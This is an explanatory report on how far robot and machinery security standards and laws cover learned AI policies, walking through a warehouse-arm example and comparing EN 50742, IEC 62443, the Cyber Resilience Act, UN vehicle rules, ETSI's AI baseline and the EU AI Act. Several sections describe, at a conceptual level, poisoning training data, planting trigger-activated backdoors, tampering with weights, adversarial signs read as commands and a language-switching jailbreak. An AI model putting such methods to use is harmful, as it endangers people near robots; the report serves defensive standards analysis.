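# How far security standards for robots and autonomous systems cover AI models and behaviour

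## How a robot's AI can be corrupted and what a standard can require

Robot security is the practice of protecting robots, self-driving vehicles and drones against people who want to steer, disable or misuse them. It developed around software that engineers write by hand, and the passwords, network links and update channels that surround it. Many newer machines also run a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data and instructions into actions. Anyone who can corrupt or mislead that model may be able to move the machine without breaking into anything else. Some standards, laws and official guidance cover the model and the machine's resulting behaviour, while others cover only access, connections and updates.

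The clearest case is the vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. The name dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2 (Understanding AI, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Google DeepMind announced its newest one in November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A few are already in commercial use. *Nomagic AI lab led by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the warehouse robotics company Nomagic runs one at a Swiss online retailer. Nomagic says the model roughly halved the rate at which robots there get stuck and need a person.

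### One command through a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot arm has to move a small box from a bin of mixed goods into a customer's carton. The warehouse's order system sends the instruction over the local network. Cameras photograph the bin, and sensors in the joints report the arm's position. The learned policy uses all of these inputs to compute the arm's next action. *When to Switch* (2026) tested a model of this kind on a real arm with two cameras. It recorded its training demonstrations at thirty steps a second, and the action at each step was seven numbers that gave a position for each of six joints and for the gripper, without identifying any object or destination.

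A large model cannot keep up if it produces such numbers one set at a time. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the meaning of a scene changes about once a second, while a robot that has to react needs 20 to 50 updates a second. Some industrial controllers need 500 or more (*Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation*, 2026). Designers therefore have the model predict a "chunk", a short run of future actions. In *Rho* (2026), the controller may carry out the whole chunk or request a new one partway through. Either way, the arm spends part of its time acting on outdated images. In one *When to Switch* configuration, the model was so slow that the arm finished each chunk before the next arrived.

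The motion controller, which is conventional software, fills in the steps between the target positions and drives the motors. Safety functions are control functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. They commonly run on a separate safety controller that has its own scanner and can stop the arm regardless of the policy's commands. Nomagic acknowledges that its model alone does not succeed 99.9% of the time, so it also surrounds the model with its older "classical" software, which catches errors and enforces safety, as Kahn describes. After the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the loop starts again.

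### Where corruption enters

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on robots by where the attacker's influence first enters this loop, and identifies twelve such points. Six kinds of corruption are enough to show the range for the warehouse arm.

The earliest attack is data poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes an attacker who inserts or modifies part of the training set. For the arm, that could be a contractor who supplies recorded demonstrations and deliberately includes a few bad ones. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoned recordings can teach a model that passing close to a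 person is safe. It adds that if developers use the poisoned model to generate synthetic training data, the fault can spread to other models that were never trained on the original recordings.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a sticker of a certain shape on a carton. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker must then also get the trigger in front of the robot's camera. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and later input.

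A more direct attack is to alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The weights are stored in a file, which someone with access to the developer's server, a download site or the robot's disk can edit or replace. A supplier can also deliver a tampered file.

An adversarial input is a sight, sound or text made to cause a model to err. It enters through the camera or microphone while the arm is operating, and it can work in two ways. A printed pattern may distort the model's interpretation of the image, or the model may read a sign in the scene correctly but treat its words as an order. Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish the two because they need different remedies. A designer needs more robust perception to counter the pattern, but countering the sign takes rules about which sources may give the robot instructions, since the words on it can be harmless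 in themselves.

An attacker who can send a robot forged commands bypasses its AI model. SecurityWeek reported a flaw in PolyScope 5, the operating system of Universal Robots' collaborative arms, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyone who could reach one network port could run commands on the controller without logging in. Universal Robots has since fixed the flaw. In July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) on a walking robot from Ghost Robotics. An attacker on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and operate its emergency stop without a password. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026) that an attacker could potentially send commands to a whole fleet of robots made by Yarbo.

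The last kind of corruption is a changed safety setting. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish maker of self-driving warehouse vehicles, shipped robots before June 2020 with default passwords on the safety controller. According to MiR's *PSA-007*, an attacker on the robot's internal network could use these passwords to disable the emergency stop, and another flaw let attackers reach that network through the robot's own wireless link. NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that navigation keeps working normally, so the change is hard to notice before an incident.

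The evidence for these six is uneven. For forged commands and changed safety settings, it comes from flaws in products already sold. For attacks on models, it comes mostly from research. Liu, Guo and colleagues find that physical tests of attacks through the sensors lag behind digital ones. Half of the 58 attack studies in their survey involve the sensors, but they warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not danger. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), who reviewed 89 studies on humanoid robots in *SoK*, knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Standard-writers today therefore work largely from demonstrated weaknesses, with few recorded incidents to draw on.

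### Why a correct file can still behave wrongly

In conventional code, programmers specify the behaviour explicitly. If a program cuts the power whenever the scanner detects an object within half a metre, an inspector can find the line that does this and test the machine at 49 and 51 centimetres. A learned policy has no such line, because its behaviour results from billions of weights acting together on the camera input.

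In a harmless example, researchers testing RT-2 put a can of cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told Understanding AI that the robot data had never contained Taylor Swift and that the model had picked up the connection from Internet data. Nobody wrote that behaviour or could have found it by reading the model file, and the same is true of behaviour that the developer would not want.

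This limits what the usual tools of software security can establish. A digital signature can show that the file on the robot is identical to the one the maker released, but not what the arm will do when a crumpled carton and an odd reflection appear together for the first time. Testing helps only for the situations tested, and Liu, Guo and colleagues note that skilled attackers design backdoors to leave ordinary performance intact. Parts of cryptography rest on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but NIST reports that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

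### Safety, security and two kinds of integrity

In traditional engineering, safety concerns accidental harm from causes such as worn parts, random faults and honest mistakes, while security concerns deliberate harm. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and that in robots, accidents and attacks often lead to the same harm. For example, a laser scanner may miss an obstacle because of an unlucky reflection or because someone fired a laser pulse at the scanner, and either can cause the same collision.

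The distinction between accidental faults and attacks still matters for standards, because the methods for preventing them differ. Safety engineers work out the highest acceptable failure rate for a safety function and design it to stay below that rate. Their calculation assumes that faults happen by chance, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. A stop function might fail by chance only once in ten million hours, yet anyone with the default password could make it fail at any time. A robot can therefore meet a demanding safety standard and still be easy to attack.

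An attacker may damage a machine's model integrity or its behavioural integrity, and either can fail without the other. Model integrity means that nobody has altered or corrupted a model's weights, training data or configuration without authorisation. Behavioural integrity means that the machine does what its makers designed and authorised it to do, even when someone tries to make it do otherwise.

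The MiR robots show that behavioural integrity can fail by itself. An attacker with the safety controller's password can prevent the robot from stopping for a person who is too close, without touching the software that steers it. The robot otherwise drives as well as before. With a dormant backdoor, the model is already corrupt, but the arm packs boxes correctly every day until a trigger appears. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe how such a planted association can survive training and pass every clean test. Checks on the file would therefore miss the MiR attack, and watching the arm would not reveal the backdoor before it was triggered.

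### How a document binds

A rule's effect depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. A law binds directly. For instance, a maker that wants to sell a robot in the European Union must meet the EU Machinery Regulation and go through conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the legal requirements. Such laws tend to state general goals and leave the engineering detail to standards.

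Harmonised standards supply that detail in Europe. The European Commission asks one of three bodies to write them: CEN, which covers most industries, CENELEC for electrical engineering, or ETSI for telecommunications. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity: authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Makers may prove compliance another way, but this is usually slower and less certain, so they have a strong reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard with nothing on training data doesn't help a maker show that it has met a legal duty about training data.

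International standards come mainly from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. They are voluntary until a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract. The same bodies also publish weaker documents under similar-looking numbers. A technical specification sets out requirements in a field that is still developing or where experts have not yet agreed on a full standard. One example is ISO/TS 15066, which tabulates how much force and pressure a collaborative robot may exert on a human body. A technical report gives information but contains no requirements, so a maker cannot fail to comply with it. Feng and colleagues regard one such report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 on functional safety and AI, as a decisive break with the old separation of safety from security. It may be one intellectually, but it does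 not oblige makers to change anything.

Official guidance is not binding by itself either. NIST calls its work on attacks against machine learning "voluntary guidance", though a public buyer can make such guidance a condition of sale. By contrast, governments negotiate regulations for road vehicles at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and a maker needs approval under a regulation before selling a vehicle in a country that applies it.

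What a standard covers also depends on who writes it. ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, has a background in machine safety. *ARC* (2026), a preprint, argues that the committee's standards evaluate robots' physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a system can recognise the limits of its authority or handle an ambiguous instruction. This assessment is not entirely neutral, because the preprint proposes its own governance scheme to fill the gap.

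### Five questions and five views

Legal force and coverage are separate matters. A binding law may contain nothing about models, and a thorough guide may oblige no one. To judge coverage, the sections that follow measure each family of documents against the same five questions. Does the document require:

1. protection of the model file against theft, replacement or alteration?
2. protection of training data, and checks on the suppliers of models?
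3. protection of the model against adversarial inputs?
4. limits on the machine's behaviour?
5. monitoring of that behaviour in service?

In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, and a sentence about poisoned data in an introduction or an informative annex imposes no requirement. The list deliberately omits passwords and encrypted links. Requiring both would stop most forged commands, but a document that does so could still get a "no" on all five points.

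The people who write and use these documents disagree about where the protection belongs. Some see a robot as a networked computer and believe that securing its software, connections and updates closes the routes that attackers actually use. Others would protect the model itself at every stage, from the collection of training data to retirement. Many machine-safety engineers prefer to assume that the model will fail at some point and to use independent controls that limit what the machine can do, whatever the model's commands. Supporters of the safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, want to judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of any one part. Some governments would restrict robots based on where they were made, because they doubt that any inspection could rule out interference by a hostile state.

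## Protecting the machine's software, connections and updates

Engineers who see a robot as a networked computer would protect its learned policy like the rest of its software and data, because the policy is stored on the robot as a file. The developer can sign that file, the robot can check the signature whenever it starts, and the update system can reject a replacement from anyone else.

Securing a robot's software, connections and updates also helps protect its AI model and behaviour, because someone who wants to alter the model's weights or forge commands usually has to break in first. Engineers already know how to close the usual routes, and an assessor can test whether they have done so without understanding the weights. Adversarial inputs are an exception, since an attacker can use a printed pattern without access to the system. But somebody has to put each pattern in front of a camera,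 whereas a flaw in an update server can expose every robot a company has sold.

### Zones, levels and secure development

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial automation, provides most of the vocabulary for this approach. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled links between zones. In the warehouse, the safety controller and the motion controller might form one zone, the computer that runs the learned policy a second, and the order system a third. A firewall on each conduit passes only the traffic that the arm needs. An intruder who gets into the order system still has to cross two boundaries to reach the emergency stop.

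Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the kind of threat it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks using simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. Suppliers state what level their components can support, and the integrator checks whether the assembled system reaches the target. The levels apply separately to seven kinds of protection, including authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality, so a zone's target can be higher for some than for others.

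Part 4-1 of the series requires the supplier to write down security requirements, model threats, test the product, deal with reported flaws and issue updates. A developer could put a learned policy through the same process, except that nobody can review a change to its weights line by line. The security levels measure how hard it is to get past a control, so a robot arm in a level 4 zone may still act on a sign that someone holds up to its camera.

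ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, began to address cybersecurity in its 2025 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the applications and cells that integrators build around it. Both address cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". They therefore cover an attack that raises the arm's speed limit, but not one that copies the learned policy or stops a packing line, unless it could hurt someone.

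### Corruption under the Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation makes protection of this kind a legal duty. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG. Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires makers to design hardware that transmits signals or data so that it is protected against accidental or intentional corruption. They must also identify and protect the software and data on which compliance depends. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide from the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, adds that no connection to another device, nearby or remote, may lead to a dangerous situation, and that the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, lawful or not.

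The European Commission asked the standards bodies to supply the engineering detail by 20 January 2026, a year before the regulation applies. CENELEC's committee on the electrical aspects of machine safety produced EN 50742 in response. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, reported that it should suit products from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools and lifting platforms. A standard that broad was unlikely to cover learned policies in much detail, and the nine main clauses of the December 2025 draft do not mention AI.

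That draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could result in a hazardous situation. This covers altered model weights if they can affect safety, but not a misleading sign seen by a robot's camera, because the camera records the sign accurately and nobody has modified anything in the machine.

The designer begins with an ordinary risk assessment, which lists the machine's hazards, and follows it with a threat assessment. The designer must then eliminate vulnerabilities that could lead to a hazardous situation, for instance by removing an unneeded interface. If the designer can't eliminate a vulnerability, they mitigate it, perhaps by requiring a login. The instructions cover any remaining vulnerabilities so that the user can compensate for them. For example, a maker might state that the machine's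 internal network must never connect to an untrusted one. This last step relies heavily on the user, whose role the draft expressly does not address.

The draft then offers two routes. Route A is for machine builders who do not use IEC 62443. For each safety function, the designer sets a safety-related security level (SRSL). The level depends on how much risk the function removes and how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, given the attacker's capability, the time available and the machine's exposure. It does not depend on how likely an attempt is, because the draft treats that as unpredictable. SRSL0 is for completely isolated safety systems and adds no requirements. The requirements for the other three levels build up as follows.

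| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Low | Moderate | Significant or critical, as with an internet connection |
| Software and critical settings | Integrity check at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
| Origin of safety software | No requirement | Verification at installation, for example by signature | Verification at installation by cryptographic signature |
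| Exchanged messages | Integrity check | Integrity check | Cryptographic protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Check against set limits | Also syntax, meaning, format and data type | Strict checks that take account of context |

If the possible injury is reversible, a designer may choose SRSL1 for a moderate attack potential and SRSL2 for a significant one.

For the lower levels, the draft's example of an integrity check is a checksum, a short number computed from the file. A checksum catches a damaged download, but an intruder who edits the file can often compute a new one to match. A cryptographic signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The clause also accepts passwords for authentication and does not rule out factory defaults, so a designer would have to catch a fault like the one in MiR's safety controllers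 during the threat assessment.

Security measures can also reduce safety. If a controller has to decrypt each message before it acts, a protective stop may come too late. The draft therefore forbids security measures that harm functional safety.

Route B is for makers who already use IEC 62443. They follow its development process and meet selected requirements from the parts on systems and components. Most of these requirements are at level 2, those in two categories are at level 1, and the draft lists none for data confidentiality. Makers may choose either route, but the requirements differ slightly. Under route A, a safety function exposed to the internet can require SRSL3. Under route B, the listed requirements stay at the level for attackers with simple means, whatever the machine connects to, unless the maker's own threat model shows a need for more.

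Both routes attach their technical requirements to safety functions. In the warehouse, the arm's protective stop therefore gets a security level, but the learned policy's file does not, because moving the arm is not a safety function. The draft also requires protection for every accessible interface that can affect safety, and a maker could reasonably include the link to the policy's computer. But the periodic integrity checks would cover the policy's weights only if the maker counted the weights as critical.

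Logging has the same boundary. The machine must automatically record changes to safety settings, safety software and software that displays safety instructions. It must also record changes to the settings of the operator's controls if those changes could create a hazard. Each record must last at least five years and be protected against tampering, and deleting the log must also leave a record. Other changes need no entry, so an engineer or intruder could replace the arm's learned policy without the change appearing in the log. The rule on version identification is similarly limited. A person must be able to use the machine or a tool such as a laptop to read out which software versions and settings are installed, but this applies only to those relevant to protection against corruption or, under route B, to safety functions.

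### New hazards and remote models

The draft's introduction states flatly that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". This is nearly true by definition, because in machine safety a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm moving near a person. The arm can crush a hand whether a program, a fault or an intruder moves it. The intruder changes the protection, and a later clause states that exploiting a vulnerability "can compromise the protective measures". The introduction's statement also lets the designer start from a finished list of hazards and ask which safeguards an attacker could defeat.

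The list of hazards has to be complete before the threat assessment begins. That is feasible for a press or a palletiser in a cage, but harder for a robot that takes spoken instructions and handles whatever is in the bin. Suppose the warehouse also sells kitchen knives, and someone gets the arm to hold one out, blade first, towards a colleague at the next station. The arm may stay below every speed and force limit, and no safety function has failed. A designer who thought only about packing closed boxes would not have listed this hazard. The draft's statement still holds if sharp objects were always a hazard and the designer overlooked them, but it then relies entirely on the designer to imagine every such hazard. The draft also holds that risk "can only be assessed in terms of its impact on functional safety", which excludes a harmful act that every safety function permits.

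The draft also states that it covers a machine's interfaces to external systems and services, but not those systems and services themselves. This limit is sensible for a robot that downloads a work schedule. Some robots, however, send their camera images to a model in a data centre and receive movement commands in return. The draft would have the maker authenticate that link and, at the highest level, reject altered or replayed messages. If someone replaced the model's weights in the data centre, these measures would not stop the resulting bad commands, because they would still arrive intact and from the right sender.

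A maker still has to consider a remote model, because another clause forbids designs that allow hazardous situations "via connections" and lists cloud services among its examples. The clause requires this result but doesn't specify a method. In practice, the maker would have to keep the machine safe whatever the remote model sends. The draft's security levels help little with that, beyond protecting the safety functions already on board.

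CENELEC's consultation on the draft ended in February 2026. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, the plan was to publish the standard in October and cite it in the Official Journal before January 2027. At the start of October, IBF Solutions reported that a final draft, FprEN 50742:2026, was in its closing vote. IBF's guide mentions no change to either statement and still presents the standard as concerned with existing safety functions, not new hazards. However, the guide describes the contents of the December text, so it is weak evidence about the final wording.

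Several groups asked the European Commission to postpone the corruption requirements until the EU's broader cybersecurity law applies, but in April the Commission foresaw no delay. A manufacturers' representative still suggested preparing a "Plan B". For some high-risk categories of machinery, makers may declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If EN 50742 is late or doesn't cover a relevant requirement, these makers need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

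### The Cyber Resilience Act

The broader Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with digital elements, whether or not they could injure anyone. Makers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must protect the confidentiality of data and the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration. They must also provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Under these rules, a maker would struggle to defend shipping robots with a shared default password. For some products, compliance with the act can also count towards the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

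The act goes further than EN 50742 on remote models. It counts remote data processing as part of the product if the maker designed it or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A robot company that runs its own model in a data centre would therefore have to secure the processing there too. It is less clear how the act applies if the company rents a general-purpose model from an unrelated supplier, and the company's duty to take care when integrating other firms' components then matters more.

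Suppliers have begun to present the act as the main one to satisfy. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* reports a talk by Sylvie Mbayin, who leads product cybersecurity at Danfoss Power Solutions, a maker of components for mobile machinery. She said Danfoss concentrates on the act because meeting its requirements also helps with the other laws. In her farming examples, an attacker on a sprayer's internal network could turn a command for 10 litres into one for 100, and manipulated calibration data might go unnoticed until the harvest came in 20% below expectation. Both examples are hypothetical, but the second is a fair argument for treating data as carefully as code, and it applies equally to an AI model's weights, which are the same kind of data.

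The first duties, which have applied since 11 September 2026, require makers to report a serious problem within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as Lider's *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje* explains. They cover severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but not flaws that nobody has yet exploited. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

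Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are arriving late too. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed two general standards for a final vote by 9 October 2026. One covers vocabulary, and the other covers principles, risk management and activities over a product's life. The first European standard supporting the act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Publication alone does not yet give makers a presumption of conformity.

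### Service robots in China and vehicles under UN rules

China's GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information security requirements for service robots. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. It grades security on five capability levels, so a hospital could ask for a higher level than a restaurant, much as a plant owner chooses a target level under IEC 62443.

Road vehicles have had binding rules for longer. UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to run a cybersecurity management system, which an authority must certify before it approves a vehicle type. The maker must show that it identifies risks over the vehicle's life, manages those from suppliers, and detects and responds to attacks on vehicles already on the road. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An annex lists threats the maker must consider, grouped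 by where they arise: back-end servers, communication channels, update procedures, human error, external connections, and the vehicle's own data and code.

Back-end servers come first on that list, while EN 50742 excludes external services. The two probably differ because car makers were already running servers that could unlock or update millions of vehicles when they began to address security, whereas machine builders traditionally had no ongoing role after selling a machine.

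UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle runs, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. They must also assess whether an update affects any system for which the vehicle holds approval and, if it does, go back to the authority. If a company retrains a self-driving car's learned policy and sends out new weights, it therefore has to check whether the car still behaves as approved, whereas the rules for factory machinery could treat the same update as a routine file change. Regulation 156 is one of the few software rules that lead to a check on behaviour, but it gives no method for doing that check on a learned policy.

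### Flaws in robots on sale

The best evidence for protecting software and connections first comes from security flaws in robots already sold. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up function of several walking robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within radio range could take complete control of a robot, and one compromised robot could infect others nearby. The researchers said they went public after Unitree stopped answering them. Later that month, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out as updates. Earlier that year, the pair had reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog, and the company said it then shut the service down.

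*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) examined another Unitree robot dog, the Go2, from its phone app to its circuit boards, and found ten vulnerabilities. Most were ordinary security flaws of the kind found in cheap home routers, including keys fixed in the software, leaked Wi-Fi credentials, an unchanging password and weak checks on who owns the robot. One involved the AI model, whose safety restrictions users could bypass by switching languages. Unitree's announcement came before the study, so it does not show whether the company has fixed all ten.

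Exploiting the flaws described earlier in robots from MiR, Universal Robots, Ghost Robotics and Yarbo also required no knowledge of the AI model. An attacker with the access these flaws give has no reason to use poisoned data or printed patterns.

A more systematic review of humanoids by Surve and colleagues arranges 39 known attacks and 35 defences in seven layers, from hardware up to interaction with people, and scores how well each defence counters each attack. They used this method to assess three robots (Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit), whose security scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. The spread is more informative than the exact scores, which depend on the review's weightings and are not probabilities of surviving an attack. Robots of roughly the same kind differ widely in how many known defences they have, which suggests that the weaker ones could improve a lot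 without any advance in AI security.

These disclosures show that conventional flaws are real, serious and common enough to deal with first, but not that they are the only flaws that matter. Researchers find what they have tools to look for, and tools for testing Bluetooth and passwords are decades ahead of tools for finding a backdoor in a learned policy. Disclosures would therefore skew towards conventional flaws even if models were just as weak. Flaws in a model can matter even when updates are signed, because a maker that signs a model already containing a backdoor will deliver the backdoor intact.

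### The five coverage questions

These documents are strongest on protecting the model file. The Cyber Resilience Act covers alteration and theft of data and programs, including weights, but only from December 2027. Regulation 156 protects the updates that carry a vehicle's model. The draft of EN 50742 protects weights against alteration if they can influence safety, and reserves its strictest checks for safety functions. Neither of its routes requires keeping the file secret. ISO 10218 also emphasises safety, while IEC 62443 can protect any file to whatever level the plant owner chooses.

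The rules mostly do not cover training data and model suppliers. Regulation 155 and the Cyber Resilience Act both require manufacturers to examine their suppliers, and the act also requires a list of software components, which could include a bought-in model. A buyer could then see where the model came from, but not whether a contractor had slipped bad demonstrations into the training recordings. None of the European or UN rules discussed here requires anyone to check for that.

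None of them names adversarial inputs either. The closest requirement is input validation in EN 50742, which must be strict and take account of context at SRSL3. But the draft describes that context in terms of syntax, boundaries and protocols, so a photograph of a sign that reads "put the box on the floor" would count as a valid image. A regulator could argue that the Cyber Resilience Act's general duty to address cybersecurity risks covers adversarial inputs, but the Act sets out no method for meeting that duty.

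EN 50742 protects a machine's existing limits on behaviour but does not set any. If the protective stop triggers at half a metre, for example, the draft aims to prevent an intruder from changing that to five centimetres. Other standards cover whether half a metre is the right distance and whether the arm should be allowed to pick up knives. Route B does include an IEC 62443 requirement that outputs go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation, but a backdoored policy that moves the arm smoothly to the wrong place would not trigger this response.

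Regulation 155 partly covers monitoring in service for vehicles, because it requires makers to watch for attacks on cars in use. For machinery, the log in the draft standard EN 50742 records interventions in software and settings, but deliberately leaves out events such as a person crossing a light curtain and stopping the machine. If the warehouse arm started reaching towards people several times a day, and the safety scanner stopped it each time, the draft would require no record of this as long as nobody had changed a file or setting.

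## Securing the AI model from training data to retirement

A digital signature cannot help if someone corrupted the learned policy before the maker signed it. Many specialists in machine-learning security therefore want separate requirements for the model, from the first training recording until the maker deletes the weights. In Europe, ETSI's committee on securing AI and JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, are turning this view into standards.

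They argue that training data shapes a model much as source code shapes a program, yet developers routinely take it from unvetted websites and contractors. If a robot arm reaches for the wrong box whenever it sees a blue sticker, an engineer cannot just correct a line of code and may have to retrain the model. Firewalls don't stop adversarial inputs. Someone with only ordinary access may be able to copy a model or reconstruct some of its training data by sending it enough questions and recording the answers.

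### From data collection to retirement

EN 304 223, published as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is the fullest set of requirements already in force as a standard. It grew out of a voluntary code from the UK government. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. This deadline did not apply to robot makers. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with any law, though a customer can still require it in a contract.

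The standard assigns its duties mainly to developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy or maintain it; and data custodians, who control the data. One company can hold all three roles.

The first duties concern data collection. A developer who uses public training data must document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording the web address and time of each download, because it expects people to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A developer who hears that a page was poisoned can then check whether the model learned from it. For demonstrations that a contractor recorded in the warehouse, documenting the source is only recommended, but the developer must still check and clean the recordings and carry out due diligence on the contractor. The standard does not specify what the checks should look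 for, and a recording in which the arm passes too close to someone's hand may look much like the others.

During training, the developer must keep a separate environment in which staff have only the access they need. Non-public training data must stay inside the training and development environments. The developer must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, which would let an investigator trace which recordings went into each version of the arm's policy. Weights that could be confidential need proportionate protection. This matters for robots because a thief with a copy of the weights can test thousands of printed patterns at home before taking one into the warehouse.

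Few robot makers train a large model from scratch, so separate provisions cover the supply of pretrained models. Anyone who uses an external component must assess its AI-specific risks. A system operator who chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, add compensating controls and share the documentation with users. Developers who pass model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes, a tamper-resistant kind of checksum, so that recipients can check that nobody replaced the file in transit.

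Developers must assess the security of every model before release, and operators must test the system again before they deploy it. ETSI recommends independent testers. Only one provision covers attacks through the camera or microphone. It requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The standard does not specify how many attacks a model must withstand, and researchers disagree about how far any test can establish a model's robustness.

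Two of the design provisions matter most once the model is deployed in a robot. The developer and operator must restrict the AI system's permissions on other systems to what its job requires. For the arm, that could mean letting the policy send target positions to the motion controller but not change the controller's settings. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the model doesn't need for its job. If a warehouse gives the policy only three kinds of instruction, the policy's ability to follow almost any English sentence is an unnecessary risk.

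The monitoring rules require operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommend that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour and track the model's performance over time. An operator who recorded the arm's movements but never checked the records could still comply, even if the arm started reaching towards people.

When a developer or operator retires a model, they must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. When they transfer a model or its training data to someone else, they must also involve the data custodians and dispose of assets securely. This matters for robots because used machines get resold. A buyer who finds a control policy on the disk of a second-hand arm could use it to prepare attacks on other arms that still run the same version.

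### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life.

Accuracy is how often the system gets its task right, and the provider must declare the level in the instructions for use. Robustness is the system's ability to withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. The provider can achieve it through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which the system's faulty outputs become its later training data. A backdoor could exploit such a loop. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a final phase of backdoor attacks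 in which the robot stores the outcome of the attack as legitimate experience, which reinforces the fault.

The cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It then names what the provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training;
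- adversarial examples or model evasion, the Act's names for adversarial inputs;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its data;
- model flaws.

The provider must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these attacks. This is unusually specific for a law, and it names threats that the rules for machinery leave out, but "where appropriate" leaves the provider a good deal of judgment.

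Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to robots. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 may never apply directly to the warehouse arm, because the 2026 amendments removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

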